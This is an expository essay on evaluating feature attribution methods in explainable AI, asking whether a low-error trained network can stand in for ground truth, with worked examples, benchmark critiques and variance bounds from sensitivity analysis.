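# Whether a Trained Network's Behaviour Can Stand In for Ground Truth When Evaluating Feature Attributions

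## What is a feature attribution, and what would count as a correct one?

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each feature of an input, that measures how much each feature contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. In a photograph, the features are usually pixels, and the numbers form a heat map laid over the picture. In a sentence, the features are words, and in a bank's customer records, they are columns such as income or age. Attributions are among the most common tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' decisions understandable to people. People need them because nobody can tell from the millions of weights in a deep neural network why it called one X-ray cancerous and another healthy.

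Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, which take a model and an input and return an attribution. These methods often disagree, so they need to be tested. In one common test, experimenters train a network on data whose important features they know, check that it makes few errors, and then compare the attributions with those features. Whether this test is sound depends on what counts as a correct attribution, which is hard to define even for very small models.

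### A model with three features

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, represents a model as a function f that takes an input x with d features and returns a single number f(x). For an image classifier, f is the score of one class, so "cat" and "dog" get separate attributions. The attribution is a vector of d numbers, one per feature. It is local, meaning that it concerns only the input x, and the same model may yield quite different scores for another input.

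Take a linear model with three features:

f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0·x₃ + 5

For the input x = (3, 4, 10), the output is 6 − 4 + 0 + 5 = 7. The obvious attribution multiplies each weight by its feature's value, which gives (6, −4, 0). The first feature raised the output by 6, the second lowered it by 4, and the third had no effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that practitioners regularly inspect these products of weight and feature value when debugging linear models.

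Suppose that the average input is (1, 4, 6), for which the model returns 3. An analyst who wants to know why this input scored 7 and not 3 would multiply each weight by the feature's distance from its average and get (4, 0, 0). The second feature's score is now zero, even though the model uses that feature, because this input's x₂ equals the average. Someone who wants to know how the output would respond to a small change in each feature would report the weights, (2, −1, 0). Each of the three lists is a correct answer to a different question, and they all agree only on the zero for x₃.

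### The main methods

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but the gradient method provides a substitute. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) approximated the network near a given image with a linear function and used the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel as that pixel's weight.

The gradient can be misleading where a function has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although only x could have raised the output. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of features (a black image, for instance). It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average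 by the change in that feature's value. The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In the example, with a baseline of 0, x gets the full score of 1.

Occlusion hides part of the input and measures how far the output falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how the classifier's output changed. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball".

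LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many copies of the input with random words or patches of pixels missing and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a small linear model to the outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The linear model's weights are the attribution.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. As defined in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), SHAP starts from the model's expected output when no features are known, reveals the features one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in expected output. It then averages each feature's credits over every possible order. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and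 its average, so SHAP would return the (4, 0, 0) above.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, whose layers produce grids of activations that keep the rough layout of the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each grid in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive values. The resulting heat map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the networks the paper describes.

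### Why the methods disagree

These procedures can disagree even when the function is fully known. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output to it, giving (1, 0). The Shapley calculation raises one feature at a time from baseline to input and averages over both orders. Raising the first feature changes nothing because the other is still at zero, so the second gets the whole 1, and the average is (½, ½). Occluding each feature separately, by setting it to zero, would give (1, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer their own answer to Shapley's, and it is hard to see what further fact about the function could show which is correct.

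Attribution methods disagree widely on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical feature rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). They conclude that the question of which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods differ in what they count as the absence of a feature and what they compare the input with.

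That seems right about exact scores, but it leaves room for a weaker standard. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) write in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that LIME and SHAP define attribution differently, but either would be plainly bad if it highlighted features that the model completely ignores. A tester who adopts this standard checks whether the method credits features the model uses, and does not worry much about how it divides the credit among them.

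Even the weaker standard has an exception, which the three-feature model can show. Suppose that x₃ equals 2x₁ + 4 in every row of the data, while x₂ varies independently of both. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP through conditional expectations, meaning the output one would expect after learning a feature's value. Learning that x₃ = 10 reveals that x₁ = 3, so the expected output rises from 3 to 7. Learning x₁ first produces the same rise, so averaging over the orders gives (2, 0, 2), and x₃ gets half the credit despite having a weight of zero. The more common approximation, which fills in missing features as though they were independent, still returns (4, 0, 0). A defender of the conditional version can fairly reply that x₃ does carry information about the output. But an auditor who reads (2, 0, 2) as a description of the model would wrongly expect the prediction to move when x₃ alone changes.

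### Two kinds of ground truth

Ground truth is the right answer against which a test is marked. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of the phrase for attributions, and an example from Zhou and colleagues shows why the difference matters. In it, a network learns to detect cancer from X-rays supplied by a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre. The centre sends many more cancer cases, and it also puts a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images.

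Diseased tissue makes a scan a cancer case, so the tissue is the data ground truth, meaning the features that determine the label in the process that generated the data. But the timestamp may have been easier for the network to detect. If the network relies on the timestamp, then the timestamp is the model ground truth, meaning the features that influence the output of the model under study. The timestamp is then a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but that the designer never meant the model to use.

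A heat map that highlights only the top-left corner is wrong when judged against the data ground truth. But if the network reads the timestamp there, the map is correct, and it shows what the hospital most needs to know before relying on the system. If the network reads tissue instead, the map is wrong. We can't tell from the scans alone which the network uses, because that depends on the network itself, which may also use some of both.

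When researchers build the data themselves and set the labels by their own rule, they know the data ground truth with certainty. It is the list of features in the rule, called the designed features. Knowing the rule doesn't tell them the model ground truth, because a model can produce the same labels from different features. In the example where x₃ always equals 2x₁ + 4, a designer could have computed the labels as x₃ − x₂ + 1. The linear model above reproduces all of those labels (for the input (3, 4, 10), both give 7) but puts no weight on x₃.

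### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if it convinces people. An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model uses, and plausible if it matches what a person expects the model to use.

An attribution can look plausible without being correct. A heat map centred on a tumour will look plausible to a radiologist whether or not the network used the tumour. A correct attribution can also look implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME attributed one of its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". This explanation was useful because nobody would have expected it. It suggested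 that the classifier was relying on e-mail headers.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who is shown a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false account of the model's reasons. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject human-provided labels as ground truth, because those labels reflect what the model should have done, and an explanation should also work for the model's mistakes.

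Explanations can help users perform better without being correct, so measuring users' performance does not show whether an explanation is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though every highlight would be a false claim about the model.

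A popular way to score heat maps is to compare them with boxes that people have drawn around the objects in photographs. Selvaraju and colleagues report a localisation error of 56.5% for Grad-CAM on one standard network, against 61.1% for maps made from gradients. They present this as a test of localisation and examine faithfulness separately. They are right to separate the two, because a box shows where the object is, not which parts of the image affected the network's output. Sundararajan and colleagues describe an image of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. A score based on boxes would count the leaf as an error, although it may well have contributed to the network's classification.

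Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. It is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. The field has largely kept this vocabulary. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the graded view.

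### Why checking is circular

If the goal is faithfulness, an attribution has to be checked against the model ground truth, which requires knowing what the network uses. But people want attributions because they don't know what the network uses. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call this the paradox of explanation evaluation in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) asks why we would still call a model a black box if we could extract its true importance scores.

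Ribeiro and colleagues counted that "Posting" occurs in 22% of the newsgroup classifier's training examples and that 99% of those examples belong to the atheism class. The count proves that the word predicted the label in the data. The evidence that the classifier relied on the word came from LIME, so anyone who doubted LIME would need other evidence.

Sometimes other evidence is easy to get. An engineer who already suspects the timestamp can compare the network's predictions on pairs of scans with and without it. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, nobody can anticipate every artefact in a natural dataset, and the unanticipated ones are what attributions are supposed to find. Still, to catch an attribution method in a mistake, a tester would only need to be certain that the network uses one particular feature or ignores another.

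Researchers have tried several ways to check whether attributions are correct. Some remove or disturb features and measure how the output changes, and some retrain the network on the altered data. Others explain models simple enough to read directly, scramble a network's weights to check that the attributions change too, or ask people to judge the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed axioms, which are properties that any acceptable method should satisfy. Many researchers build a dataset with designed features, train a network on it until the error is low, and treat the designed features as the correct attribution. This relies on the low-error assumption that a network with low error uses all the designed features and ignores the noise, so that the data ground truth and the model ground truth are the same.

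## Why do evaluations treat a low-error network as having learned the right features?

Researchers who test attribution methods on data of their own making usually work in five steps:

1. They make a dataset in which a known rule sets the labels from the designed features, and they add other features that are random noise.
2. They train an ordinary network on the data.
3. They check that its error is low, preferably on data it has not seen.
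4. They run the attribution methods on the trained network.
5. They score each attribution by how well it matches the designed features.

The argument depends most on the third step, because low error is the main evidence that the data ground truth is also the model ground truth.

The procedure is popular. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists about fifty papers under synthetic datasets in its online catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations. According to the catalogue, the "central assumption" is that "accurate model predictions imply alignment with the intended rationale".

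Some researchers explain only the inputs that the network classified correctly. Amiri, Weber and colleagues did this in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, when they tested LIME on tables generated from equations. Their networks reached 96% and 97% accuracy on a table about travel times, but only 82% on one about travel distances. They dropped the wrong predictions "for a fair assessment", since those would mislead LIME. But dropping them doesn't change the network, which may be using the wrong features on the remaining rows too. Both networks reached 100% on a third table, about loan applications, but they were tested on the same 54 rows they had trained on and may have memorised them.

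### Two claims in one assumption

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sums up the low-error assumption in the phrase "all and only", meaning that the network uses every designed feature and nothing else.

A network that ignored a designed feature would lack information it needed for some inputs and would get them wrong. A noise feature carries no information about the label, so a network that relied on one would make extra mistakes on new data. A network that makes few mistakes therefore seems to have done neither. Zhang and colleagues object that training does not guarantee this.

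Different scores depend on different claims. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are designed features and x₃ is noise. If the network ignores x₂, a faithful attribution gives x₂ no credit and so gets a lower result on any score that rewards finding all the designed features. A faithful attribution also gets a lower result on any score that penalises credit outside the designed features if the network uses x₃, because it credits x₃.

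### Tables with ten random columns

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, built four tables that other researchers have since reused. Each row has ten numbers, drawn from bell curves, and a label of 0 or 1. *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022), which uses 10,000 training rows and 10,000 test rows for each table, writes the probability of label 1 as 1/(1 + g), where g varies by table:

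- **XOR:** g = exp(X₁X₂). The other eight columns are noise.
- **Orange skin:** g = exp(X₁² + X₂² + X₃² + X₄² − 4). The label depends on whether the first four numbers place the row inside or outside a sphere.
- **Nonlinear additive:** g = exp(−100 sin(2X₁) + 2|X₂| + X₃ + exp(−X₄)). Again, the first four columns are the designed features.
- **Switch:** X₁ comes from a bell curve centred on either 3 or −3. In the version of Chen and colleagues, the first case applies the orange-skin formula to X₂ to X₅, and the second applies the nonlinear additive formula to X₆ to X₉.

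In the XOR table, a row with X₁ = 2 and X₂ = −1 has an 88% chance of label 1. If X₂ is 1 instead, the chance falls to 12%. Neither column predicts the label on its own, so a network that does better than guessing must use both.

Chen and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on each table. They wrote that one could safely assume it had "successfully captured the important features, and ignored noise features, based on its error rate". This states the low-error assumption explicitly, with the "all" claim first and the "only" claim second.

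They give no error rate alongside it, which matters for these tables. The labels are random draws, so even a model that matched the XOR formula exactly would get more than a third of the rows wrong. A "low" error on that table can only mean one close to the best attainable. In the nonlinear additive table, the sine term ranges from −100 to 100, while the other three terms usually add up to less than 10. X₁ therefore determines most of the labels, and a low error is weak evidence that the network has learned X₂, X₃ and X₄.

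Chen and colleagues scored each attribution method by having it rank the ten columns for each row and taking the median rank of the designed features. Their own method, L2X, trains a second network to pick out the most informative features. It beat its rivals on the nonlinear additive and switch tables, and nearly every method did well on orange skin. But a method can get a perfect score while ranking a designed feature last. With four designed features, ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a median of 2.5, and so do ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 10.

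Akhavan Rahnama also objects that in every table except the switch table, the designed features are the same in every row, so a method could do well without adapting to the individual input. The designed features do vary in the switch table, but the two bell curves for X₁ overlap around zero, and he argues that all of X₂ to X₉ could count as important for rows in that region.

### Shapes on uninformative backgrounds

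In photographs, a classifier can often infer the answer from the background. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, mention classifiers that miss a cow because it is standing on a beach, or report a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. They therefore used CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. They trained a network on the original CLEVR images to answer questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" by choosing one of 28 answers. They then explained its answers to about 140,000 questions on 10,000 new images. The rendering process records which pixels belong to each object, so they had an exact mask of the cyan sphere.

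The background is the same grey plane in every scene and can't help with any answer, so they assume that "the relevant information for the considered prediction task is on the objects". The scenes also have objects close together or partly hidden behind one another, which makes it harder for a network to recognise a shape by the empty space around it.

This is a good argument that the background gives the network no clue to the answer. The argument is weaker for the other objects in the scene, because the network has to rule them out to find the tiny cyan sphere. Arras and colleagues also scored the heat maps against a looser mask that covers every object. For harder questions, which involve counting or comparing, they found no unique way to define the relevant objects and made three different masks. So even a dataset's designer may have to judge what the designed features are.

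They proposed two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of the heat map's total relevance that falls inside the mask. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. Suppose an image has six pixels with scores of 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the mask covers the first and third. The mass accuracy is (4 + 2)/10 = 0.6. The two highest-scoring pixels are the first and second, and only the first is in the mask, so the rank accuracy is 0.5.

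Mass accuracy doesn't depend on the "all" claim, because a heat map with all its relevance on one edge of the sphere would still get a perfect score. This is sensible because Arras and colleagues accept that a network may rely on only part of an object. Rank accuracy is stricter because it is measured over the K highest-scoring pixels, and the edge would supply only some of them.

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) pasted circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, onto crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background gives no clue to the class. Four networks of different designs reached around 99% accuracy on test images with backgrounds they never saw in training. Under these conditions, Domeniconi and colleagues write, "we can reasonably assume"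 that the regions the networks rely on match the shapes.

The networks must get the class from the shape, because someone who could see only the background would have to guess. But they may not use the whole shape. Zhang and colleagues ask how anyone could tell whether a network recognises a square by its entire area, its straight lines or just its corners. Domeniconi and colleagues score each heat map by its cosine similarity to the mask, which reaches its maximum only if the map covers the whole shape evenly. Their argument about backgrounds supports the claim that the networks use only the shape, but their score also requires the networks to use every pixel of it.

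They use these similarity scores to decide which of several metrics best identifies good heat maps, and they aim to apply those metrics to photographs that have no ground truth, so an error here would also affect evaluations on photographs. Their preferred metric came first on the shapes. It roughly tied with an older metric on FunnyBirds, a second synthetic dataset where the score comes from removing parts of the bird.

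### A million artificial climate maps

A mask shows which features matter but not by how much. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, designed a benchmark with an exact number for every feature. They generated a million artificial maps of monthly sea-surface temperatures, each with 458 grid cells. The values show how far each cell is from its seasonal average, and the correlations between cells match real observations. Each cell i has its own function Cᵢ, which consists of straight segments with random slopes and equals zero at zero. The quantity to predict is the sum

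F(X) = C₁(X₁) + C₂(X₂) + … + C₄₅₈(X₄₅₈)

The cells add up without interacting, so cell i contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) relative to a baseline of zero. For example, if a cell's function has a slope of 2 above zero and 0.5 below it, a value of 3 contributes 6 and a value of −3 contributes −1.5.

All 458 cells are designed features, so the main question is whether the network has learned the right function for each. Mamalakis and colleagues trained on 900,000 of the maps and kept the rest for testing. They generated far more data than real climate records contain so that the network would become almost perfectly accurate. They write that it is fair to use the ground truth as a benchmark "only under this condition", and that some discrepancy will always remain because the network is never identical to F. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a related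 benchmark for convolutional networks, repeats the condition. Its network classified slightly more than 99% of the test images correctly, and the paper concludes that any mismatch should come mostly from the attribution methods and less from poor training.

This is more careful than the statement in *Learning to Explain*, because it treats the match between network and rule as a matter of degree. It still assumes that a small error in the total indicates small errors in the 458 parts. Neighbouring cells tend to warm and cool together, so a network could assign some of one cell's effect to its neighbour and barely change its predictions. Mamalakis and colleagues mention that users can remove the correlations by generating the cells independently.

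### Graphs with planted motifs

A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Graph neural networks make predictions about whole graphs or single nodes. In BA-shapes, a common test for explanations of these networks, researchers generate a large random graph and attach many copies of a five-node motif shaped like a house. The network must predict each node's role in the house, and the house is the correct explanation.

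Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020), used BA-shapes along with several tasks about molecules. They trained 195 configurations of each type of network and kept the most accurate tenth, all of which scored above 95%. In one task, the network predicts a measure of solubility that a standard formula calculates by adding up a fixed weight for each type of atom. They concede that networks might learn to predict this value without following the formula, but say that "the achieved accuracy on this task" suggests otherwise. They don't explain how the accuracy rules out the alternative.

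The design of their other molecule tasks gives a better reason to treat a low-error network as having learned the right features. In one task, the label is positive if a molecule contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl group. The dataset has equal numbers of molecules with both groups, only fluoride, only carbonyl, and neither. A network that detected only fluoride would be wrong about every molecule that has fluoride without carbonyl, and could score no more than 75%. An accuracy above 95% therefore rules out that particular way of ignoring a designed feature.

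One of their results should make readers cautious about the solubility argument. The attributions agreed less with the ground truth later in training, even without overfitting, and this decline did not follow the networks' performance on new data. So two versions of a network with similar accuracy can give different results in step 5, and an evaluator can't tell from their accuracy whether the network or the attribution method is responsible.

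Other graph researchers reject the inference more openly. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) calls evaluation against a planted subgraph "sometimes flawed" because there is not always a guarantee that the network used the subgraph.

### The case for the practice

Most of these researchers know that low error doesn't prove a network has learned the right features. They continue with the procedure partly because it is cheap. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues point out that ground truth for realistic images and text requires human judgement, which is expensive, slow and subjective. In a synthetic graph task, a program can compute the right answer for every example.

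The procedure also tests explanations of a real trained network, which is what people want explained. Akhavan Rahnama, despite his criticisms, considers this its main benefit. One alternative is to explain a model simple enough to interpret directly, such as logistic regression, but he notes that an attribution method that succeeds on such a model may still fail on a deep network. Zhang and colleagues instead set a network's weights by hand, but they acknowledge that an evaluation based only on such networks might be biased.

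These evaluations also leave the network and its inputs unchanged. Arras and colleagues object that other tests blank out pixels, scramble weights or retrain the network, and so judge an explanation using an altered input or model. Mamalakis and colleagues add that deleting features can show that one method found features more important than those its rivals found, but not that it found the most important ones.

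Finally, the designer controls the data and can remove shortcuts in advance, as with the shared backgrounds and the balanced molecules. I think this is the strongest part of the case, because it gives a reason to expect the network to use the designed features that doesn't rest on accuracy alone. The assumption is therefore stronger for some datasets than for others, and high accuracy is better evidence on those datasets.

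### How many papers report the accuracy

Relying on the low-error assumption requires knowing the network's error. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, tabulated fifteen papers on explaining graph neural networks that classify nodes, and recorded whether each reported its network's test accuracy. Eight did (seven of the eleven that proposed a new method and one of the four that compared existing methods). Most of the reported accuracies lie between 0.81 and 1.00, but one paper's networks ranged from 0.48 to 0.79.

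Some of the missing accuracy figures matter less than others, because not all fifteen papers compare explanations with a planted ground truth. At least one of the surveys instead measures how predictions change when parts of the graph are removed. If a paper does use planted motifs, readers cannot check step 3 without the accuracy figure.

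## What does low error guarantee about the features a network uses?

A weak version of the low-error assumption is provable. If error means the average squared difference between prediction and label, a few lines of algebra show how strongly noise features can affect a network with a given error, and how low the error must be to guarantee that the network uses a particular feature.

Suppose a model f predicts a label Y from an input X. The best possible predictor, f*, returns the average label of all inputs with the same features. In symbols, f*(x) = E[Y | X = x], where E stands for an average over the data distribution. If the labels are partly random, even f* makes errors, so the useful quantity is the excess error, which is the squared error of f minus the squared error of f*. The errors of f* average zero at every x, so the cross term disappears when one expands the square. This leaves

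excess error of f = E[(f(X) − f*(X))²]

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard fact that f* minimises squared error. The two bounds below and the calculations in the examples are my own, except where I name a source.

### How far noise can move the output

Divide the features into the designed features S and the noise features N, and assume that N adds no information about the label once one knows S. Then f* depends only on S. Hold S fixed and let N vary. The best predictor stays constant while f moves around. The average squared distance between a varying quantity and a constant is never less than the quantity's variance, so

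E[Var(f(X) | S)] ≤ excess error of f

The left side is the average variance that the noise causes in the output when the designed features are held fixed. For example, suppose the label is x₁ and the network computes 0.9x₁ + 0.2x₂, where x₂ is noise and the two features are independent with variance 1. The excess error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The noise accounts for 0.04 of this, and the wrong weight on x₁ for the other 0.01.

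Zhou and colleagues argue that any reliance on uninformative features harms performance, so the share of attribution those features receive should fall to zero as performance improves. The bound makes this argument precise and supports its first claim. The second claim also requires the attribution to shrink along with the variance, which some attributions don't do.

The XOR table of Chen and colleagues shows why the bound uses excess error. The best predictor of its 0-or-1 labels has a squared error of about 0.217, and a model that always outputs ½ has an error of 0.25. A network with an error of 0.225 has an excess error of only 0.008, even though its total error is not far below that of the constant model. Noise can therefore cause a variance of at most 0.008 in the network's output, while X₁ and X₂ cause a variance of about 0.033 in the best predictor's output.

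The bound fails if a noise feature adds information beyond what the designed features provide, as a suppressor variable does by cancelling noise in another feature. The bound can also hold but be uninformative, as when the label is x₁ and the supposed noise feature x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Fixing x₁ then fixes x₂, so the left side of the bound is zero for every model, including one that uses only x₂. The bound therefore limits the effect of noise only to the extent that the noise varies separately from the designed features.

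### When low error proves that a network uses a feature

A model that ignores feature j gives the same output to any two inputs that differ only in that feature. Hold all the other features fixed and let xⱼ vary. Now f is the constant and f* moves around, so the same fact about variance gives

excess error of f ≥ Tⱼ, where Tⱼ = E[Var(f*(X) | all features but j)]

Any network whose excess error is below Tⱼ must therefore use feature j. Tⱼ is the highest threshold that guarantees this, because a model that averages f* over the values xⱼ could take, given the other features, ignores xⱼ and has an excess error of exactly Tⱼ. If a network's excess error is at or above Tⱼ, its error alone doesn't determine whether it uses the feature.

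Statisticians already know this threshold from sensitivity analysis, which studies how much each input of a system contributes to the variation in its output. Divided by the variance of the label, Tⱼ is the total Sobol index, which *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) describes as the proportion of explained variance that a model loses when feature j is removed. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, the increase in the lowest possible error when the feature is unavailable, divided by the label's variance. These works use the index to measure a feature's importance, but here it determines how accurate a model can be without using the feature. If the best predictor explains 95% of the label's variance (an R² of 0.95) and a feature's index is 0.10, then any model with an R² above 0.85 must use that feature.

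Williamson and colleagues define importance in the same way for other measures of performance, including accuracy, and the same argument applies to them. A classifier that ignores a feature cannot be more accurate than the best classifier built from the remaining features. The accuracy limit on Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues' balanced molecules is one example.

But Williamson and colleagues are describing the data, and they warn that a highly predictive feature may play a minimal role in a given algorithm. We can use Tⱼ as evidence about a network only by comparing it with the network's excess error.

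An evaluator may also want to know how much the network uses the feature. Let Vⱼ be the average variance that xⱼ causes in the network's output while the other features stay fixed. Then

√Vⱼ ≥ √Tⱼ − √(excess error)

The reason is that the root-mean-square difference between the network and f* is √(excess error). Subtracting from each function its own average over xⱼ cannot increase that difference, and it leaves functions of size √Vⱼ and √Tⱼ, so these sizes differ by at most √(excess error). For a feature with Tⱼ = 1 and a network with an excess error of 0.04, √Vⱼ is at least 0.8, so the feature causes at least 64% as much variance in the network's output as in the best predictor's. This guarantee is useful for a strong feature, but it disappears when Tⱼ is no larger than the excess error.

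### Weak features and copies

Take the rule y = x₁ + 0.1x₂, where the features are independent and each has a variance of 1. The label's variance is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. A model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂ has a squared error of 0.01, so its R² is 1 − 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99. Many evaluators would wrongly take that score as proof that the model had learned the rule. The thresholds are T₁ = 1 and T₂ = 0.01, so nearly any reasonably accurate network must use x₁, but only an error below 0.01 guarantees that it also uses x₂.

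The problem gets worse as the number of designed features grows. Mamalakis and colleagues' climate benchmark has 458 grid cells. If the cells were independent and equally influential, each would account for about 0.2% of the variance, and we could be sure that a network used any particular cell only if its R² were above roughly 0.998. The real cells are correlated, which lowers the error thresholds, so the network has to be even more accurate.

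Suppose the label is x₁ and a second feature, x₂, is perfectly correlated with x₁ because it is a copy. Every model of the form a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ then has zero error. The model uses only x₁ when a = 1 and only x₂ when a = 0. When a = 5, it computes 5x₁ − 4x₂ and depends heavily on both. If both features equal 3, multiplying each weight by its feature's value gives these three models attributions of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (15, −12), and each is correct for its own model. Both thresholds are zero, because a model missing one feature can use the other instead.

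Imperfect copies cause a milder version of the same problem. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.95, T₁ falls from 1 to 1 − 0.95², or about 0.10. At a correlation of 0.99, it falls to about 0.02. Bénard and colleagues point out that two strongly correlated variables both have small total Sobol indices, even if both are influential. They consider this desirable for selecting a few predictive features, since one of the pair is redundant. It is less helpful to an evaluator who needs to know which of the two a network uses.

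Low error can establish that a network uses information from a group of features, even if it doesn't show which member supplies it. For example, a model that ignored both x₁ and its copy would have a squared error of at least 1, so a network with a lower error must use at least one of them. Neighbouring pixels are often near copies of each other, so low error is better evidence that a network uses an object than that it uses each of the object's pixels.

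### Effects that the error barely registers

Suppose that the label is x₁ and a network computes

f(x) = x₁ + 0.05 sin(100x₃)

where x₃ is noise that follows a standard normal distribution. The sine term never exceeds 0.05 in size, and its average square is 0.05²/2 = 0.00125. The network therefore has an R² of 0.99875. But the wave is steep. Its slope is 5 cos(100x₃), with a root-mean-square value of about 3.5, while the slope for x₁ is always 1. On about 87% of inputs, the gradient method would rank the noise feature above the designed one.

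Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give x₃ a score of 0.05 sin(100x₃), which is tiny for every input. Neither this score nor the gradient is wrong. If x₃ changes by 0.03, the output can change by nearly 0.1, whereas the same change in x₁ changes it by only 0.03. A benchmark that penalizes any credit given to noise features would penalize the gradient, even though it correctly describes how the network responds to small changes.

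No better inequality of the same kind can rule this out. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2016) discusses an upper bound on a feature's total Sobol index when inputs are independent. The bound is a constant times the feature's mean squared gradient, divided by the output's variance. For a standard normal feature, the constant is 1. Engineers use this result to screen out unimportant inputs with little computation, because a feature whose gradient is almost always tiny cannot cause much variance.

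The proof in *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024), which covers a more general version of the inequality, shows why it works in only one direction. The proof holds the other features fixed and subtracts the function's average over the feature of interest. This leaves a function of one variable that averages zero, which cannot get far from zero without a slope. But a function can have a steep slope and stay close to zero if it changes direction repeatedly, as the sine wave does. In the example, the variance from x₃ is 0.00125 and the mean squared gradient is 12.5, which is 10,000 times larger. A low error does not rule out this exact wave, although ordinary training may never produce it.

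Accuracy can hide much larger effects than squared error can. Let x₁ be either 1 or −1 and determine the class, let x₃ be noise between −1 and 1, and let a classifier compute the score

x₁ + 0.5x₃

and choose the class by the sign. When x₁ is 1, the score lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and when x₁ is −1, it lies between −1.5 and −0.5. The classifier is right every time. It must use x₁, since a classifier that ignored x₁ could only guess. Yet the noise can move the score by up to half as much as the designed feature, and a faithful attribution of the score will credit it.

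Reporting the training loss instead of accuracy doesn't necessarily help. If we multiply the score by 20 and convert it to a probability with the logistic function, the correct class always gets a probability above 0.9999, so the loss is close to zero. But for x₁ = 1 the score still ranges from 10 to 30 depending on the noise. The first bound applies to the probability, which hardly changes. So whether the noise matters depends on which output we explain, and many evaluations explain the score. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, for example, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) take gradients before the network converts its scores to probabilities.

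### Inputs that never occur in the data

Both bounds use averages over the data distribution, so they don't limit a network's output for inputs that never occur. In the example with copies, every real input has x₁ = x₂, so the models a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ agree on all real inputs. But changing x₂ to zero while leaving x₁ at 3 gives an output of 3a, which can be any number, depending on a. Adding a term such as 1,000(x₁ − x₂)² to any of these models would also leave its error unchanged.

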